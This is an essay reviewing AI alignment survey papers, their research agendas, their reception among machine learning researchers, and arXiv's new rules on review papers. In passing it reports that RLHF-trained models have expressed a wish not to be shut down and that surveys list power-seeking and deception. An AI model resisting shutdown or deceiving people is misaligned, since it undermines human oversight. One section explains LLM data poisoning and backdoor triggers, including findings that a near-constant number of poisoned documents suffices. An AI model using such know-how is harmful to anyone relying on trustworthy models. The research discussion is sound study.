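Casper et al. list 11 items that they say companies using RLHF in high-stakes systems should disclose to the public or to auditors. Five concern the feedback, including how the company chose and trained its raters. Two concern the reward model, including how the company handled disagreement among raters. One is a report on tests of the finished model, and the other three cover wider safety measures, such as outside audits and plans for correcting failures after release. OpenAI disclosed some of this in its account of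 the GPT-4o update, which identifies the new reward signal and describes the tests. But OpenAI published the account only after the failure, and did not give the weights on the different rewards.

When Casper and colleagues announced the survey on an online forum, one reader asked whether the case for transparency was specific to RLHF. They replied that the main advantages of transparency were not, though some of the items were. Another reader complained that key citations were missing and listed several papers, including some the reader had written. Casper and colleagues said they would consider adding each one. They reviewed more than 250 papers but described no systematic search, so a newcomer cannot tell whether they judged a missing paper unimportant or never came across it.

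### Eighteen challenges and more than 200 questions

Anwar and colleagues cover a much wider range of problems. They list 18 challenges in three categories: seven in the scientific understanding of large language models, six in methods for developing and releasing them, and five that involve society as well as technology, such as whose values a model should have. The discussion of every challenge ends with research questions, 214 in all, each meant to be about the size of a dissertation. The technical parts assume no more than a first-year graduate student in machine learning would know.

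One challenge is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in a model's training data. Attackers often aim to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger such as an unusual phrase. The trojans that interpretability researchers plant work in a similar way. Anwar and colleagues consider such attacks highly plausible because most training data comes from unvetted sources, namely the internet and crowdsourced workers, yet they note that few researchers had studied them. Their six questions include which stage of training is most vulnerable and whether experiments on later stages can stand in for experiments on early ones, which take more compute. They also ask how to find and remove a backdoor in a finished model, and how a model's size affects its vulnerability.

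Six months later, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) noted that studies still disagreed about the effect of size. It also reported that one kind of attack worked when only 0.001% of the data in the first stage of training was poisoned. A year after that, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) gave a fairly clear answer. It found that attacks on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters needed almost the same number of poisoned examples, although the largest model trained on 20 times as much clean data. This contradicts the assumption in earlier work that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would mean that larger models take more poisoned text to attack because they train on more data.

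Suppose 200 poisoned documents are enough to attack a model trained on a million documents. Researchers had assumed that attacking a model trained on 20 million would take 4,000, but the new finding implies that about 200 would still be enough, or 0.001% of the training data. Large models are therefore easier to attack than researchers had thought, because an attacker has more places to hide the same few documents. However, the experiments only covered models with up to 13 billion parameters, and subtler attacks may not follow the same pattern.

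The finding also casts some doubt on the other survey's view of poisoning by malicious raters. Casper and colleagues considered this problem tractable because companies can select raters better and check their work. If feedback data behaves like web text, which would need testing, a company would have to catch nearly all malicious raters rather than just keep their share low.

Other questions have seen less progress. Anwar and colleagues asked how to make human evaluation robust against known biases. In July 2026, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* was still proposing a way to detect one such bias, which a reward model can learn and training can then amplify. Anwar and colleagues also asked for a better model of human preferences than Bradley-Terry, but Shapira and colleagues still used Bradley-Terry as their main case.

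### Choosing a problem from the lists

The question about size was good for a newcomer because it was clear what to vary and what to measure, and either answer would have been informative. Many questions on the list are more open-ended. Anwar and colleagues also ask what the right concept of a capability is, and whether governments should try to moderate the pace of AI progress. Both questions matter, but a student could work on either for years without knowing whether they had finished.

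Even a well-posed question can be too expensive for most doctoral students to answer. Answering the one about size meant training a series of models from scratch, the largest with 13 billion parameters. The term "dissertation-sized" describes how much thought a question needs and doesn't account for the computing budget.

Casper and colleagues give a newcomer less to start from, because most of their entries identify a problem without turning it into a research project. To study the problem that "humans can be misled", for example, Wen and colleagues had to find tasks with known answers and separate what is correct, what people approve of and what training rewards. The survey does group problems by the stage of RLHF where they arise, which shows which part of the system a solution would have to change. A separate section sorts possible remedies by the same stages. Anwar's 18 challenges have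 no such common structure.

Neither survey says which problems to work on first. The "tractable" and "fundamental" labels could support opposite choices. A student might pick a tractable problem because it can be solved, or a fundamental one because companies improving RLHF will not solve it for them. Anwar and colleagues admit that some of their challenges may disappear as a side effect of making models more capable, but they don't estimate which ones, and a student would want to know that before spending four years on one.

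Anwar et al. favoured challenges that were relatively undisputed, ready for research and relevant to present or forthcoming models, and left out speculative ones. This makes the list easier for a sceptical machine learning researcher to accept. It also relies on the assumption Amodei and colleagues made in 2016, that work on problems researchers can already study will help with the problems they cannot study.

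## Acceptance by machine learning researchers and by publishers

A sceptical researcher may start to take a survey seriously before weighing its arguments, because she respects the work of some of its authors, because a journal in her own field accepted it, or because its format is familiar from reviews of computer vision or robotics. Once a survey has defined a term, she can also cite the definition in her own paper instead of defending the idea from scratch. Surveys could therefore improve the standing of alignment research among machine learning researchers, even if they persuade none of them that the risks are serious.

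### Authors, journals and terms

Casper's coauthors on the survey include Anca Dragan at Berkeley, Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford and Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT, all well known for work on how robots can learn from people. But Dragan and Hadfield-Menell had already worked on safety, for example in "The Off-Switch Game", a 2017 paper about when a machine has reason to let people switch it off. Their names could attract readers from outside alignment research, but their involvement doesn't show that the survey won over any outsiders.

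The survey by Anwar and colleagues is somewhat better evidence of acceptance by machine learning researchers. Its authors include Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, and Danqi Chen and Yejin Choi, who are best known for research on language processing. However, all three are among the 16 authors listed as advisers, who may have contributed much less than the writers.

In May 2023, two months before the first of the four surveys appeared, many prominent AI scientists signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). Well-known researchers may have co-authored the surveys because the subject had already become respectable.

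Peer review is better evidence of acceptance than an author list, because reviewers have to read the paper. TMLR accepted three of the surveys, and *ACM Computing Surveys*, which covers all of computer science, published Ji et al. in 2025. ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, lists Casper and colleagues' survey as a 2025 poster, more than a year after TMLR published it. None of these venues specialises in safety. However, TMLR mainly asks its reviewers whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested, so it can accept a survey even if most machine learning researchers think the subject is unimportant.

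There is also some evidence that later researchers use the surveys as reference works. Field tested how well AI experts knew the ideas of AI safety, using terms from two literature reviews, Everitt et al. and Ji et al. At least one paper from 2026 also takes the terms RICE and "backward alignment" from the surveys.

### What researchers liked to read

In 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns ran a pilot study of which introductions to AI safety appealed to machine learning researchers. They contacted randomly chosen authors from three major 2021 conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), and 28 took part. The participants rated short pieces from 1 to 7 on how much they liked them, how much they agreed with them and how informative they found them.

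A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt came first on the combined scores, followed by a talk by Gates and an essay by Sam Bowman, then pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell. Participants tended to dislike a piece by Ajeya Cotra and to dislike one by Joseph Carlsmith even more. Both were popular among effective altruists, whose movement supports a lot of work on AI risk.

In their comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and wanted to hear from AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and a focus on existential risk (the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects). Gates and Burns concluded that the field needed more short technical primers, more published papers to share, and more collections of problems that machine learning researchers could start on immediately. Two years later, Anwar et al. published a very large collection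 of such problems, though at about 100 pages it was too long to serve as a short primer.

Some people who read the results online objected that liking a text is different from being persuaded by it, and that the pilot had not asked participants whether they had changed their minds. Others objected that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, so researchers could enjoy them without accepting anything they had doubted before. But Gates's talk was about alignment and existential risk throughout, and it still shared second place. That counts against the idea that researchers only like texts that avoid the subject, although the participants probably knew that Gates was running the study.

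A third objection was that participants might have responded to the authors' reputations. One reader suggested repeating the study with the names swapped. Gates agreed that status probably mattered but doubted that they had the money or the access to researchers to do this. If reputation explains the ranking, well-known co-authors would help a survey, but the case for a technical style would be weaker.

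The pilot tested only short readings, which Gates and Burns had chosen partly for their length. The results give some reason to expect that machine learning researchers would prefer Casper et al. to a philosophical essay, but little evidence about whether someone who enjoys a blog post would open a review of more than 250 papers.

### How far the vocabulary has spread

Field studied whether researchers know the ideas, which is closer to the surveys' purpose. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and 111 replied. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated their familiarity with four ideas from safety and four from ordinary machine learning. The table gives the share who had never heard of each idea or had only heard of it.

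| Idea | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence: systems with different goals tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition: AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |
| Empirical risk minimisation: learning by reducing the average error on the training data | 43% | 26% |
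| Markov random fields: a way to represent how uncertain quantities depend on one another | 41% | 44% |

(Field's abstract puts the share who had heard of instrumental convergence at only 21%. In the results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

Scalable oversight is the most relevant of the safety terms, since Amodei and colleagues named it in 2016 and Casper et al. and Anwar et al. both discuss it. Yet more than half of the respondents had at most heard of it. Ordinary specialisation explains some of this, because 43% knew as little about empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in learning theory. But the gap was much wider among academics, 63% of whom had at most heard of scalable oversight, compared with 26% for empirical risk minimisation.

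These figures do not measure how many people the survey papers reached. Field did not report which respondents had read one, and those who knew the terms could have learned them from colleagues, blogs or the news. The figures also come from a single round of questions, so they cannot show whether familiarity was rising.

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes from not knowing the research. Survey respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, and their answers alone would produce some correlation.

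In a small experiment, Field also asked respondents to rate their agreement with nine statements about AI before and after reading a randomly assigned passage. The passages came from an essay by Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a dramatic forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and, as the baseline, a *Wired* article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but Field found no statistically significant effect.

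This is weak evidence that reading makes no difference. Only 87 people got past the passage, so each text had about 22 readers if they divided evenly. By a rough calculation, comparing the final answers of two groups that size would usually miss a difference smaller than about one point on the five-point scale. Reading a passage for five minutes is also very different from working through a survey over several weeks.

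Field acknowledges other weaknesses in the sample. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Actual familiarity among machine learning researchers could therefore be lower than the table shows.

### Whether the surveys played down catastrophic risk

One reader of the 2022 pilot complained that researchers seemed to like arguments for AI safety that left out its main concerns. A critic could similarly say that the surveys won acceptance by saying little about catastrophe. If so, someone could join the field without considering the danger that led others to found it, and might choose a research problem that has little to do with it.

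The charge fits Anwar et al. best, because they give priority to challenges that are "not speculative" and tell readers who are "not primarily motivated by safety" that many of the problems are interesting in their own right. But they also call the pace of progress "especially alarming" when the tools to ensure safety are missing. They discuss several routes to serious harm, including warfare, hazardous biological and chemical technologies, and collusion between AI agents, but do not say how likely any of them is to end in catastrophe.

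Peer review did not require surveys to avoid discussing catastrophic risks from AI, although some authors chose to leave them out. Casper and colleagues report that models trained with RLHF have expressed a wish not to be shut down, and they discuss the difficulty of supervising models more capable than people. Ji et al. include power-seeking and deception in their catalogue of misbehaviour. Bereska and Gavves say in their abstract that interpretability could help "prevent catastrophic outcomes", and TMLR accepted the paper.

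In the discussion of the pilot, defenders of a gentler approach argued that researchers who start thinking about uncontroversial problems may be more open to the larger argument a few months or a year later, and might even work it out for themselves. A critic replied that choosing arguments because they convince people, rather than because they are true, is manipulation. The defenders answered that they had never proposed saying anything false, and that directing attention to a topic leaves people free to reach their own conclusions.

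That answer is reasonable for an essay meant to start a conversation. It works less well for a research agenda, because a student may choose a dissertation topic from the list and never come back to what it left out. An agenda can cover only problems that researchers can study now, but it should clearly identify the dangers this excludes.

Survey papers may also need less caution than the pilot suggested. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% agreed with both statements. For these readers, a survey paper could discuss catastrophe openly as long as it did not exaggerate the evidence.

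### arXiv's rule on reviews

All four surveys first appeared as preprints. Since 31 October 2025, under a change announced in *Attention Authors*, arXiv has required computer science reviews to pass peer review at a journal or conference before it will consider them. The rule also covers position papers, which argue for a point of view. Authors must submit proof of acceptance, and arXiv is likely to reject papers without it.

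arXiv presented the change as stricter enforcement. According to The Decoder, arXiv said that reviews had never been an official content type and that moderators had accepted them at their own discretion. 404 Media reported that this discretion had favoured reviews of academic interest by known researchers, so a well-known name could already help a survey reach its readers. arXiv's page *Policies for specific content types* does not name review articles among either the accepted or the rejected types, but it does allow books that contain "current reviews". It also puts "proposals for future research" among the types that arXiv typically rejects. A moderator who read that strictly could object to a research agenda even if it were not a review.

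arXiv made the change because it was receiving too many review papers. It reported hundreds a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies", and blamed language models for making such papers easy to produce. Moderators cannot rely on authors to disclose their use of AI. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* cites a check of 200 computer science papers in which only 1% disclosed it.

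Researchers had complained about AI-generated surveys too. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) argues that mass-produced surveys repeat one another, include invented citations and make the few that offer insight hard to find. It compares them to a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a website with requests so that real visitors cannot get through. Such surveys add to what Olah and Carter's essay calls research debt, because each one gives readers more to read and explains little.

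arXiv published no figures on how many of the reviews were machine-written, so Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, estimated them. They used a language model to separate reviews from other computer science papers by title and abstract, then ran two programs that detect machine-written text. With one of these, they classed 43.3% of the reviews from 2025 as machine-written, against 23.3% of other papers. With the other, corrected because it had wrongly flagged 13.1% of reviews written before ChatGPT, the figures were 28.2% and 18.9%. When they ran the first detector on full texts, its percentages fell by about half, but reviews still had the higher rate.

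This supports arXiv's claim about reviews, but reviews made up only about 12,000 of the 153,000 computer science papers in 2025. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that there were almost six times as many machine-written papers of other kinds, and conclude that the rule makes little sense as a way to save moderators' time.

Elazar and Antoniak may be underestimating the rule's value to moderators, because their data cover only papers that arXiv posted, and moderators also had to deal with the ones they rejected. They accept that the rule may also have been meant to stop the kind of paper that a model can write most easily. They doubt that this reason will last, because AI systems are getting better at producing ordinary research papers too.

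Elazar and Antoniak also object that the rule affects some subjects much more than others. Reviews and position papers make up 49.2% of arXiv's Computers and Society category, but only 5.7% of Machine Learning and 2.4% of Computer Vision. Among topics, "Safety Research" had the highest share, at 59.7%, though this label comes from a general library database and may cover much more than AI safety. They warn that Computers and Society could lose half its papers. That is an upper limit, since arXiv still accepts reviews that have passed peer review.

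### How long the four surveys would have waited

The table gives a rough idea of how long the rule would have delayed each of the four surveys. It shows the time from the first preprint to acceptance, or to publication where only that date is known.

| Survey | First preprint | Accepted or published | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | July 2023 | TMLR, December 2023 | About 5 months |
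| Ji and colleagues | October 2023 | *ACM Computing Surveys*, 2025 | 14 to 26 months |
| Anwar and colleagues | April 2024 | TMLR, accepted 2 September 2024 | 4 to 5 months |
| Bereska and Gavves | April 2024 | TMLR, 2024 | At most 8 months |

A five-month delay would have been annoying but probably not serious for a list of open problems. Ji et al. would have lost much more, because beginners could read the preprint while its authors were still revising it, before the journal version came out. The waits might have been shorter if the authors had known that they needed acceptance first and had submitted to a journal sooner. But these four surveys all succeeded, and a survey that no journal accepted would never qualify. Reviewers who think a new subject too speculative could keep its first survey off arXiv altogether.

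Authors can still post a review elsewhere while they wait. Stanford researchers, for example, can use the Stanford Digital Repository, which immediately gives a preprint a permanent identifier. A large team with famous members could probably attract readers by posting on a personal website. Unknown authors depend more on arXiv, where researchers look for new papers.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv introduced a second restriction, which limits each submitter to two new papers a month and three under consideration at once, in all subjects. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they generated almost 9,000 support requests. Submissions still rose to about 42,000 in October, the limit's first month, according to Times Higher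 Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

The submission limit should matter little to a survey with dozens of authors. It applies to the person who submits the paper, so large teams can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. Revised versions have a separate limit of one a week after the fifth version, which is enough to keep a survey current.

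Avasthi (2026) objects to both rules. She sees the rule on reviews as gatekeeping driven by anxiety about AI, and thinks that champions of open science are accidentally building journals. She complains that the monthly limit ties the amount of science arXiv publishes to its volunteer moderators' time. She also notes that rejected papers count towards the limit. Someone who submits a review without proof of acceptance may therefore lose one of their two submissions for the month, as may someone who submits a research agenda that a moderator classifies as a review.
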